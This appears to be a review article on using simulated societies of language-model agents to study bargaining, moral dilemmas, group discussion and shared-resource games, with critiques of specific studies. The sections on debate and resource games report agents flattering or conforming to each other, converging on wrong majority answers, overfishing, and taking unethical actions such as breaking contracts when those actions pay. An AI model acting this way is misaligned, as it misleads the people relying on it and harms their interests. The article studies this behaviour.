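# Studying moral reasoning, cultural difference and negotiation with simulated societies of language model agents

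## What is a simulated society of language model agents, and how is one built?

A simulated society of language model agents is a computer experiment in which two or more programs, each running on a language model, interact under fixed rules for one or more rounds. The agents might divide a sum of money, argue over a moral dilemma, vote, or try to agree on a name for an object. Researchers record what happens and treat it as evidence about social life, for instance about why people cooperate or how a norm becomes established.

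Social scientists have usually put such questions to paid volunteers in a laboratory. Agents are cheaper, and a researcher can rerun the same society with a single detail changed, which is impossible with a group of people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve models through five standard social experiments, for a total of 9,115 runs on one consumer graphics card. Researchers disagree about how far results like these hold for people.

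### The language model and its training

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this from a very large body of web pages, reference works and computer code. To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. Because the same prompt can produce different replies, researchers repeat each simulation many times and average the results.

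After this initial training, a model can continue almost any text but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore add post-training, which trains the model to work as an assistant using examples of instructions with good responses, and often human ratings. Most simulations depend on post-training because an agent has to follow the rules of a game. Post-training also narrows the model's answers. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the sameness of model output to both stages, since text prediction favours the typical continuation and post-training favours what users like. One of their examples is a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one below the other player's. People's requests vary widely, with a median of 17. The models that Gao and colleagues tested in 2024 asked for 19 or 20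 almost every time. A model's tendency to please users can also distort results. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, tended to trust other players more than people do. Unlike people, it also changed its behaviour when simply told to trust the other player.

Western and English-speaking cultures take up far more than their share of the training text, as Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) note in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. Much the same populations dominate behavioural research, and psychologists call them WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Several of the studies that Anthis and colleagues review found that model answers overrepresent the opinions of wealthy, young and politically liberal people in WEIRD countries. A simulation can therefore agree with a published experiment and still be a poor guide to most of the world,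 because the experiment and the training text overrepresent the same populations.

### One agent's turn

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model and a harness, the ordinary computer code that builds each prompt, calls the model and processes the answer. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness, which the researcher writes, supplies whatever makes an agent look like a continuing member of a society.

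A turn begins with the prompt. It usually opens with the persona, which identifies the agent and may be a full biography or just "You are Agent C". The rules come next, with a list of permitted actions, followed by memory, a record of earlier events in the game. In Bin Tareaf's standard set-up, agents saw a table of only the last five interactions. The prompt ends with the observation, which is what the agent needs to know about the present moment, such as the current offer.

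The harness sends all this to the model, parses the reply for an action in an agreed format, and discards the rest. (Bin Tareaf let agents add a reason, and stored it, but only the formatted action counted.) The harness then updates the shared state, which holds things like balances, votes and the round number. Agents can affect one another only through this state, which the harness draws on when it builds the next agent's prompt.

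Small decisions in this code can substantially affect the results. For example, the harness needs a rule for replies that contain no valid action. If agents must converge on one name from a list, replacing every garbled reply with the first name on the list will create some agreement even if the agents do not coordinate. Bin Tareaf ran a control that replaced each garbled reply with a random name instead.

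In simulations that last for many simulated days, the full record of an agent's life grows too long to put in every prompt, so the harness stores memories outside the model and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. Many designs add extra model calls for reflection, which condenses stored memories into general conclusions, and planning, which drafts what the agent will do next. Taillandier and colleagues describe these modules as chained prompts, so a "reflective" agent is still a language model generating text from prompts.

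### A complete round

The ultimatum game makes a convenient example. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum. The other, the responder, accepts the division or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The prompt and replies that follow are inventions for illustration. For the proposer, the harness might send the model this:

> You are Agent A, a 34-year-old shop owner. You and Agent B have 100 points to divide. Decide how many points to offer B. If B accepts, you keep the rest. If B rejects, you both get nothing. You have never met B and will not meet again. Begin your reply with the word OFFER and a whole number. You may add one sentence of explanation.

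Suppose the model returns "OFFER 40. B may turn down anything much lower." The harness finds the number, checks that it lies between 0 and 100, and writes it into the shared state. It then builds a prompt for B with B's persona, the rules from the responder's side, and the fact that A has offered 40 points. The harness leaves out A's explanation unless the design lets the players talk. If B's reply begins with "ACCEPT", the harness credits 60 points to A and 40 to B, adds a line to each agent's memory in case they play again, and ends the round.

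A and B can be the same model, called twice with different prompts. Bin Tareaf's basic ultimatum games use this setup, so the responder sees only offers that the same model tends to make as proposer.

### Four games and how people play them

Much of the research uses four games from experimental economics, because each has simple payoffs and a long record of human play. Researchers compare a simulation against the human benchmark, the published result of experiments in which people played the same game.

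*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers in the ultimatum game offered 40% of the sum on average. Responders rejected 16% of offers, and did so less often when the share offered or the whole sum was larger. A responder who cared only about points would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

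In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other cannot reject the split, as the responder can in the ultimatum game. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but people give away 28% on average, according to the earlier meta-analysis that Bin Tareaf uses as a human benchmark. The average offer in the ultimatum game is higher, at 40%, which suggests that proposers are partly generous and partly afraid of rejection, though the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

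A public goods game extends the conflict to a group. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool; the experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it out equally, whoever contributed. In Bin Tareaf's version four agents start each round with 20 points, and every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each of them. A player who contributes $c_i$ ends the round with

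$$20 - c_i + 0.4 \times (\text{sum of all contributions}).$$

Each point contributed therefore leaves the player who gives it 0.6 points worse off and earns the group 1.6. If all four give everything, each finishes with 32 points, against 20 if nobody gives. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the free-rider finishes with 44 and the others with 24. In some versions, players can also spend points to reduce one another's earnings, which lets contributors punish free-riders.

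In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West found that across 237 games with 17,940 participants, contributions started at 49% of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. The common interpretation is that most people give as long as others do, and cut back when they see free-riders profit. Burton-Chellew and West argue instead that many players begin confused and learn from their own earnings that giving costs them money. As their explanation predicts, contributions fall faster when a player's own choice accounts for more of that player's payoff. In ten games they examined where giving everything was best for both the individual and the group, players still started at only about 66%. This dispute makes the human results awkward to use as a benchmark, because even if a group of agents reproduced the human curve exactly,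 nobody could yet say which human motive, if either, it had reproduced.

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in Bin Tareaf's experiments, a player earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, but two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. In the repeated version, the same pair plays several rounds, and each player can reward or punish what the other did before. If both know which round is the last, standard theory still predicts no cooperation, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

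People cooperate anyway, and how much depends heavily on the set-up. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the three with ten-round games, players cooperated in 17%, 38% and 52% of choices the first time they played the whole game, and in 47%, 66% and 57% the last time. In that last game, they cooperated in 67% to 93% of opening rounds but in no more than 27% of final rounds. They had mostly learned to cooperate as long as the other player did, and to defect near the end. The same economists also ran a new experiment, in which cooperation in the thirtieth repetition was 52% for an eight-round game with a modest gain from defecting and 7% for a four-round game with a large one.

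*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) found across 96 studies that the temptation to defect against a cooperator best explains differences in cooperation between repeated games of fixed length. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reports that when players know of no last round, cooperation is more likely if the game has an equilibrium that supports it, which roughly means that the prospect of later retaliation makes defection unprofitable. A cooperation rate for agents therefore means little without the payoffs and the number of rounds. Bin Tareaf's benchmark for this game combines a range of human cooperation rates with a decline in cooperation over the rounds and a rise in defection at the end.

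### Where the method comes from

Simulated societies are older than language models. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner, Anatol Rapoport's "tit for tat", cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996) became a standard reference for agent-based modelling, the wider approach in which a population of agents follows a few explicit rules and the researcher observes the patterns that result. These agents could not talk, and van Duijn and colleagues note that modellers struggled to verify that the agents behaved realistically.

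Social scientists first used language models as stand-ins for individual respondents. In work published in 2023, Argyle and colleagues, Horton, and Aher and colleagues ran surveys and classic experiments on models instead of people. The same year, Park and colleagues released their "generative agents", 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville who kept daily routines, formed relationships and planned a party. Both the simulations and the literature have grown quickly since then. AgentSociety, a simulator from 2025, runs more than 10,000 agents. In August 2026, Taillandier and colleagues searched one database for work since 2023 that combined language models with social or agent-based simulation, and found 1,258 distinct records.

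### Three purposes

Researchers use these simulations for three purposes, which they often mix. Suppose agents in an ultimatum game offer an average of 50 points out of 100.

For a researcher who wants to predict people, that is an error of about ten points. Anthis and colleagues have this purpose in mind when they define a social simulation as one that yields data usable as if they came from human subjects. Such a simulation's usefulness depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the human benchmark. Fidelity can be high when respondents are simulated separately. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across 70 experiments on Americans, after adjustment for measurement error. No agent responded to another in that work, so it doesn't show how closely groups of interacting agents would match people.

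Someone exploring a theory may not mind the ten points. They want to know whether offers fall when the responder loses the veto, or when proposers hear about past rejections, and they treat the result as a hypothesis to test on people later. Taillandier and colleagues accept this use if the pattern holds under a new random seed, a reworded prompt and a different model, and if evidence could refute the claim. For causal explanations, they also ask for a model with explicit, inspectable rules, in which the language model handles only limited parts.

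The last purpose is to study AI agents for their own sake. Businesses and individuals already let such agents buy, sell and write messages for them, so it is useful to know how two agents split 100 points, whether or not people would split them the same way. An average offer of 50 is then a finding in itself and needs no human benchmark, although it applies to a particular model and harness and may not hold if either changes.

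### What the method suits

Simulation with language models is most promising for social processes that people carry out mainly by talking and that researchers have already studied in human experiments, such as bargaining, persuasion and group discussion of a moral question. The model's training text contains many examples of these processes, and researchers can compare the simulated outcomes with published results.

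The case is weaker where people's behaviour depends on bodies, places or long stretches of time. Anthis and colleagues point out that training text records what people say online more than what they do. An agent that reads about hunger or losing a month's wages also experiences neither. In long simulations, an agent's identity and sense of place may depend on which memories the harness retrieves, and Taillandier and colleagues warn of inconsistency over time. They also think that models of this kind cannot, on their own, support precise forecasts, such as an election result or the size of a policy's effect.

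Processes that start with unusual people are also hard to simulate. A bank run, for example, can begin with a few exceptionally nervous depositors. If post-training has pulled every agent towards the same reasonable answer, the simulated town may contain no such depositors, no matter how varied the agents' written personas are.

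## Do agents judge moral dilemmas differently in groups than alone?

When people discuss a moral dilemma together, they often accept harm for the greater good more readily than they do alone. Groups of agents shift the same way on some dilemmas, but there is little evidence that they do so for the same reason.

### Results and rules

In two moral dilemmas, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the first, you can flip a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, you are on a footbridge beside a large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. Either action kills one person to save five. Psychologists call the switch dilemma impersonal, because the harm is indirect, and the footbridge dilemma personal, because you would harm someone with your own hands.

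In a utilitarian judgment, an action is acceptable if it does the most good for the most people, even if it breaks a moral rule. In a rule-based, or deontological, judgment, some actions are wrong however much good they do. Most people give the utilitarian answer to the switch dilemma and the rule-based answer to the footbridge dilemma. In *Empathy for others' suffering and its mediators in mental health professionals*, about 82% of respondents would flip the switch, but about 14% would push the man.

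### What discussion does to people

The main human benchmark comes from two experiments described in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) and published as a journal article in 2022. Groups of four or five people judged each dilemma privately, then agreed on a joint judgment, then judged it privately again. In one dilemma, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would sink a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. The joint judgments were more utilitarian than the private ones made before or after the discussion. The discussion left private opinions unchanged, so members had agreed to a verdict they did not necessarily share, which psychologists call normative conformity.

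The second experiment, held online, also measured anxiety, which fell during and after the discussion. Keshmirian suggests that being in a group eases the stress of breaking a moral rule, which makes people more willing to endorse breaking it.

Another possible explanation is that discussion draws attention to consequences. Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*) used a statistical model to separate the possible causes. They found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to moral norms or reluctance to act.

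Not every study finds that people become more utilitarian in groups. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, adults chose "no action" more often in groups than alone, while adolescents made similar choices in both settings. A simulation whose groups become more utilitarian therefore matches some human experiments and contradicts at least one.

### Six models, alone and in discussion

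The main study of agents is *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025). It tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, an agent read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three agents discussed the dilemma for six rounds and ended every message with a rating. Each agent then wrote a final argument and rating, which the prompt described as private. In the main experiment, all the agents in a group ran on the same model and had no persona except a name.

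The researchers compared the two conditions with a regression for ordered ratings, which gives estimates in log-odds rather than points on the seven-point scale. The overall estimate was 0.31, which means that discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.4. For personal dilemmas, the estimate was 0.594, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. If agents alone rated an action in a personal dilemma above the midpoint 20% of the time, they would do so about 31% of the time after discussion. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. Keshmirian and colleagues later presented a poster with slightly different estimates, 0.635 for personal dilemmas and −0.02 for impersonal ones. Ratings shifted in both pairs and triads, with no significant difference between them.

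All six models shifted, but by very different amounts. Gemma 3 had the largest estimate, 1.65, which would raise the same 20% to 57%. GPT-4.1 had the smallest, 0.57, and its shift was significant in triads but not in pairs. As a check on the ratings, 112 people in the United States judged how strongly a sample of the arguments supported a utilitarian view. Their answers correlated at 0.58 with the agents' own scores, so the scores seem to track utilitarian reasoning, though loosely.

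The agents resemble people less than the headline finding suggests. In Keshmirian's human experiments, the group's joint judgment shifted but people's private opinions did not. The agents' shift appeared in ratings they gave privately after the discussion, when they no longer had to agree with anyone. However, an agent's final prompt includes the whole discussion, so its "private opinion" may be only a continuation of that text. The ratings also have no consequences for the agents, and do not show whether an agent would break a rule to get a reward.

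Besides giving agents others to talk to, the group condition used a prompt that set consensus as the goal and invited agents to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. The solo prompt did neither, and the solo agent answered only once. Perhaps longer reflection would have moved a solo agent just as far. The researchers tested this by having a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning. Paper Notes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a machine-written summary of the study, reports no significant shift in that test, but the poster gives no figure for it. Reflection does not always lead people to favour results over rules. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments by Ng and colleagues in which thinking about reasons made participants more sensitive to moral norms.

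### Testing for the human reason

An agent that accepts pushing the man might be giving more weight to the five lives, giving less weight to the rule against killing, or favouring action over inaction. The footbridge dilemma cannot distinguish these explanations, because the outcome favours acting and the rule forbids it. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to separate them by estimating sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Rokosz and colleagues state their conclusion about people in the same terms.

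The model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the respondent goes by consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, the respondent goes by the norm. If neither settles the matter, the respondent chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. The chance of reaching the last step and choosing action is therefore

$$r = (1-C)(1-N)(1-I).$$

To estimate the three quantities, researchers need four types of dilemma:

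| Type | Better outcome comes from | Norm favours | Chance of accepting the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-congruent | Acting | Acting | $C + (1-C)N + r$ |
| Action-incongruent | Acting | Not acting | $C + r$ |
| Omission-congruent | Not acting | Not acting | $r$ |
| Omission-incongruent | Not acting | Acting | $(1-C)N + r$ |

The footbridge dilemma is action-incongruent. An example of an action-congruent dilemma is one where a rule requires you to help somebody and helping also does the most good.

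If discussion raises C and leaves N and I unchanged, as in Rokosz and colleagues' human groups, acceptance should rise in both action types and fall in both omission types. The rise should be larger in action-incongruent dilemmas than in action-congruent ones, where the norm already leads many respondents to accept. For example, with N and I both at 0.5, raising C from 0.2 to 0.4 increases acceptance from 40% to 55% in action-incongruent dilemmas, but only from 80% to 85% in action-congruent ones.

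The agents do not show this pattern. When Keshmirian and colleagues pooled the six models, ratings rose significantly only in action-congruent dilemmas (estimate 0.33, p = 0.045). In the first version of their paper, they interpret this as greater sensitivity to outcomes and liken it to the human result. But an increase in C should have shown up most clearly in the action-incongruent dilemmas. Greater attention to norms or a weaker preference for inaction would also raise action-congruent ratings, because the outcome and the norm both favour acting in those dilemmas. The result isn't evidence for the human explanation, though it doesn't rule it out, since ratings in the other types may have changed by amounts too small to detect. The researchers compared ratings by type and did not report estimates of C, N and I, which would have been a more direct test.

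The results for individual models are even harder to interpret. The paper's first version describes estimates of 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and −0.87 for Llama 3.3 as shifts in the same, utilitarian direction, despite their opposite signs. It also reports that Llama 3.3 groups favour the worst outcomes in action-congruent dilemmas, although acting produces the best outcome in these dilemmas by definition. The descriptions of the models also changed between versions. The first version describes GPT-4.1 as a model that breaks rules when the gain is large enough, while the poster describes it as an "impartial utilitarian".

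Baron and Goodwin, in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that the CNI model relies on a substantial number of "perverse" answers to congruent dilemmas, such as rejecting an action that both the norm and the outcome favour. They think respondents give these answers because they disagree about which norm applies or which outcome is worse. The agents' one significant pooled change was in a congruent type of dilemma, so six rounds of discussion may only have changed how the agents understood it.

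There is also no clear counterpart to the drop in anxiety that Keshmirian measured in people. A text classifier labelled 20% of solo arguments and 24% of group arguments as fear, a slight rise, while disgust fell from 39% to 19%. These labels describe the wording of the arguments and may have nothing to do with what produced the ratings.

### Impartiality or tolerance of harm?

Keshmirian and colleagues also used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which asks how far respondents agree with general moral statements. It separately measures impartial beneficence, the view that everybody's welfare counts equally, and instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. A consistent utilitarian would score high on both, but people often hold one attitude without the other. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not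 reflect impartial concern*, found that people who accepted sacrificing one person to save several did not show more impartial concern for others, and tended to be more self-centred and more lenient about clear moral wrongs.

These are the estimates for each model. A positive number means a higher score in groups than alone, and an asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

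| Model | Dilemma ratings | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | −0.27* | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (triads only) | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | −0.23* | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 0.12* | −0.43* |
| QwQ | 0.69 | −0.77 | 2.61 |

According to the paper's text, impartial beneficence rose significantly in groups across the pooled models, and the abstract gives "enhanced impartiality" as one explanation of the shift. The estimates for individual models suggest the opposite, with impartial beneficence falling in five models (significantly in three) and rising significantly in none. Instrumental harm rose significantly in five.

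A sign error might explain the contradiction, since a chart in the appendix labels its comparison as running from group to solo. But reversing every sign would make most groups less willing to cause harm, which is hard to reconcile with their higher ratings of harmful actions. The paper's account would hold only if the error affected the impartial beneficence column alone. In the published estimates, agents become more tolerant of harm as a means but no more impartial, which makes them more like the people Kahane and colleagues describe than like a utilitarian philosopher.

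Another test in the appendix compares dilemmas about causing harm with dilemmas about allowing it. Only Qwen3 and QwQ became significantly more utilitarian about causing harm, and Qwen2.5 became less so. The figures for Qwen3 and QwQ are identical down to the standard error, which looks like a copying mistake.

The study's solid finding is the shift in personal dilemmas, which appears in all six models. The explanations for the shift are poorly supported, and none of the data show that agents shifted because they had become more sensitive to consequences. Even if the agents' judgments matched those of humans perfectly, it would still be unclear whether they reached them by the same process, as it is in bargaining.

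### Could the agents simply be conforming?

A simpler explanation is that agents agree with whatever the others have written. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) collects earlier evidence that models in a debate may flatter one another, give up a position without a good reason, or yield to a more assertive partner.

Agents have a strong tendency to agree when they debate in groups. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gave groups of three agents questions with known answers. By the twelfth round of debate, 94% to 99% of the groups that had begun in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents only reflected. Among groups that split two to one and then became unanimous within three rounds, 73% to 83% settled on the majority's initial answer, and they often did so even when it was wrong.

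This can explain why agents end up close together, but not why they end up more utilitarian. If two agents on the same model start from the same range of ratings and meet in the middle, their average will not change. If they follow the majority, groups should move further in the direction their members already lean. On personal dilemmas, average solo ratings ran from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all on the "unacceptable" side of the midpoint. Following the majority should therefore have pushed the ratings down, but they went up.

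A discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues print in full suggests how conformity might still contribute. An occupying enemy tells a parent to hand over one of two children for fatal experiments, or lose both. The first agent rated choosing a child at 2, and the second answered with 3. The next two ratings were 4 and 5. After three more messages at 5, the second agent proposed 6 and the first agreed. The first agent then gave 7 in private. During the discussion, each agent praised the other's last message and repeated much of it, often with the phrase "moral resilience", before deciding that a somewhat higher score might be justified. If agents keep agreeing and then adding a little, their ratings will rise beyond the range they started from. One transcript cannot show how common this is, or why the small additions should favour harm.

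The poster also describes an experiment in which the researchers instructed agents to reason either by rules or by results. In pairs where both agents reasoned by rules, ratings became more utilitarian by 0.377 during the discussion. Agreement alone would not produce this shift, but it could have occurred because ratings that start near the bottom of a scale have more room to rise than to fall, or because the initial instruction lost influence as the discussion grew longer. In mixed pairs, ratings became less utilitarian by 0.323. If the two agents had met halfway, the average would not have changed, so the rule-based agent must have had more influence.

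Pairs of agents on the same model became more accepting of harm than agents alone (estimate 0.29), while pairs on different models became less accepting (−0.30). Keshmirian and colleagues recommend diversity as a remedy for the utilitarian shift, but their results are less clear. The estimate for pairs of models of different sizes is 1.40, which, read in the same way, is a much larger shift towards accepting harm, although Paper Notes describes it as a reversal.

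Which agents yield to others in a debate depends on the models and the order in which they speak. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts. They took the conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts that had divided commenters most. The agents debated for up to four rounds and were told not to change a verdict just to agree.

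A group's moral leaning can come from the member that changes its verdict least often. When both agents in a pair answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% of its debates with Gemini, while Gemini changed its own in 41.2%. In debates with Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict 3.1% of the time and Claude 28.2%. GPT-4.1 found the person asking not at fault in roughly 80% of its first verdicts, compared with about half for Gemini, so when GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed, they usually cleared that person.

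This changed when the agents spoke in turn. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated each model's inertia, or how much more likely it was to repeat its own last verdict, and its conformity, or how much more likely it was to give a verdict for each time another agent had already given it. In turn-based discussions, GPT-4.1 and Gemini both conformed strongly, and their verdicts depended heavily on which agent had spoken first. GPT-4.1 seems to stick to a verdict once it has given one, but to follow other agents if it sees their verdicts first.

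When two agents moved from disagreement to consensus, their stated reasons converged along with their verdicts. The overlap between the values in their explanations grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. This is consistent with persuasion, but the agents could have copied each other's reasons as easily as their verdicts.

Human groups do not always follow the majority either. In *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (2024), groups of three discussed whether controversial actions were acceptable. The groups that reached agreement often included people who held extreme views with little confidence, and a confident moderate who had the most influence on the result. The researchers describe this as mediation. Copies of one model without personas are unlikely to differ in confidence the way three strangers do, so a simulation would probably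 have to build in those differences to reproduce this mediation.

In Keshmirian and colleagues' study, the agents spoke in turn, and the second agent saw the first one's rating before giving its own. Collecting every agent's rating before the discussion, and varying who speaks first, would show how much of the shift depends on the first rating. Hiding the ratings during the discussion would show whether the arguments alone can produce the shift.

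## Do agents keep to moral rules when breaking them pays?

An agent loses nothing by rating an action as wrong, so researchers test agents in games where they can gain points, or avoid elimination, by taking more than their share or breaking an agreement. Some models nearly always cooperate in these games, while others almost never do. Many failures look more like poor planning than greed. Adding a single sentence can also reverse how agents vote.

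### The shared lake

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If $S$ is the stock and $H$ the total catch, next month's stock is

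$$\min(100,\ 2(S-H)).$$

The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months.

The five agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. Each agent then catches 120 tons in a year. If each takes 11 tons instead, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and in the fourth month they empty the lake, having caught only 39 tons each. The decline speeds up because fish caught this month cannot reproduce. Even if only one agent takes 11 tons and the other four stay at 10, the lake is empty in the sixth month unless somebody cuts back.

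Overfishing therefore usually hurts the agent that does it. The agent can still gain if the others reduce their catches to save the lake, or if they are about to empty it anyway. A collapse can come from greed, distrust or bad arithmetic, and the survival rate alone doesn't show which.

### Which agents save the fish?

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two mathematically equivalent scenarios about grazing and river pollution. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The others never succeeded, and most exhausted the resource in the first month. The researchers collected no human data, so these figures measure agents against a sustainable outcome and can't show whether people would do better.

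Many of these models seem not to have foreseen the consequences. When they chose a harvest on their own, outside the simulation, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Scores on this test explained 92% of the variation in survival time between models.

Talking helped agents limit their use of the resource. Among the four most successful models, agents that could not talk overused it by 22% compared with agents that could. In most conversations, agents agreed on a catch limit at or below the sustainable level. They made excuses for overfishing or threatened to punish it in only about 1% of messages.

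The researchers also tried universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody did that?" They added a one-sentence warning to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival time rose by four months on average. But this may not show moral reasoning, because the warning also gave the agents the sustainable limit, already calculated. A fairer test would give some agents only the limit and others only the question.

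In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) raised total gain in GovSim from 207 to 400 without any moral appeal. The agents could not talk to each other. The researchers replaced a baseline prompt that had each agent predict what the others would do with one that had each agent work out from the situation how the group should divide the task.

Cooperation was also fragile. After four GPT-4o agents had played for three months, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. Full survival fell from 53% to 33%.

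Newer models do better on average, but not uniformly. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight of them in a modified fishery where an agent starves if its catch and savings come to less than seven tons in a round. These are the results with plentiful fish, from five runs per model:

| Model | At least one agent reached round 12 | Reached round 12 and nobody starved |
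|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The first column averages 73%, compared with GPT-4o's 53% in 2024. The comparison is rough because the rules differ and Rehm used only the fishery. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but its agents caught so little that most of them starved.

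### When the profitable choice is the wrong one

In GovSim, a selfish agent that plans ahead has good reason to protect the lake. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann et al., 2025) introduces MoralSim, in which self-interest conflicts with morality. It places the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in stories where getting the highest payoff requires something unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. The researchers compared each model's choices in the plain game with its choices in three moral settings.

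The agents showed no general preference for the moral action. Their behavior differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not more ethical overall. The agents' choices depended heavily on the game and on whether their own survival was at stake.

Rehm created a harsher conflict by shrinking the lake until it could feed only four of the five agents. The agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, and pass them by majority vote. Exiling one member early enough would save the rest. Agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Across all versions of the lake, they passed only 1.6% of the exile laws whose preview named a victim, compared with 35% of laws limiting catches.

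Rehm's follow-up experiments suggest that this apparent refusal to sacrifice a member depended on voters seeing a victim. He kept the same law and changed only its details and what voters saw. Votes in favour rose from 8% when the preview named the agent to be removed to 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so that the preview showed no victim. Most voters had understood the law, since about two-thirds of those who saw its usual one-line summary mentioned the removal in their reasons.

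Short notes added to the ballot had even larger effects. When the lake could not feed everyone, 34% of agents voted for their own removal. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest cut it to 2.5%. Support for removing another agent fell by 10 percentage points with a note that the victim would die, and by 28 with a note that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning. The ballot also asked whether the vote raised an ethical concern. More than 90% of answers were yes in every condition, so agents nearly always expressed concern, whichever way they voted.

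### Punishment, rules and unfair treatment

In SanctSim, from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents in a public goods game chose whether to join an institution that let members punish free-riders. Most conventional models joined, and free-riding fell. Most reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, stayed out. They suffered more free-riding and earned less, both individually and as a group. (Punishment does not always help, and one audit of agent simulations found that it lowered contributions.)

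*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies in this area that give people and agents the same tasks. It tested 104 agents and 104 people recruited online. In its simulation, ProSim, participants first rated how willing they were to do things like donate, volunteer or recycle. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o averaged 4.13 and people 4.23. The two also ranked the scenarios similarly, with a correlation of 0.955, though this is based on only six scenarios. Enforced rules raised agents' willingness more consistently than any other policy. Financial incentives, which worked well on people, had mixed effects on agents.

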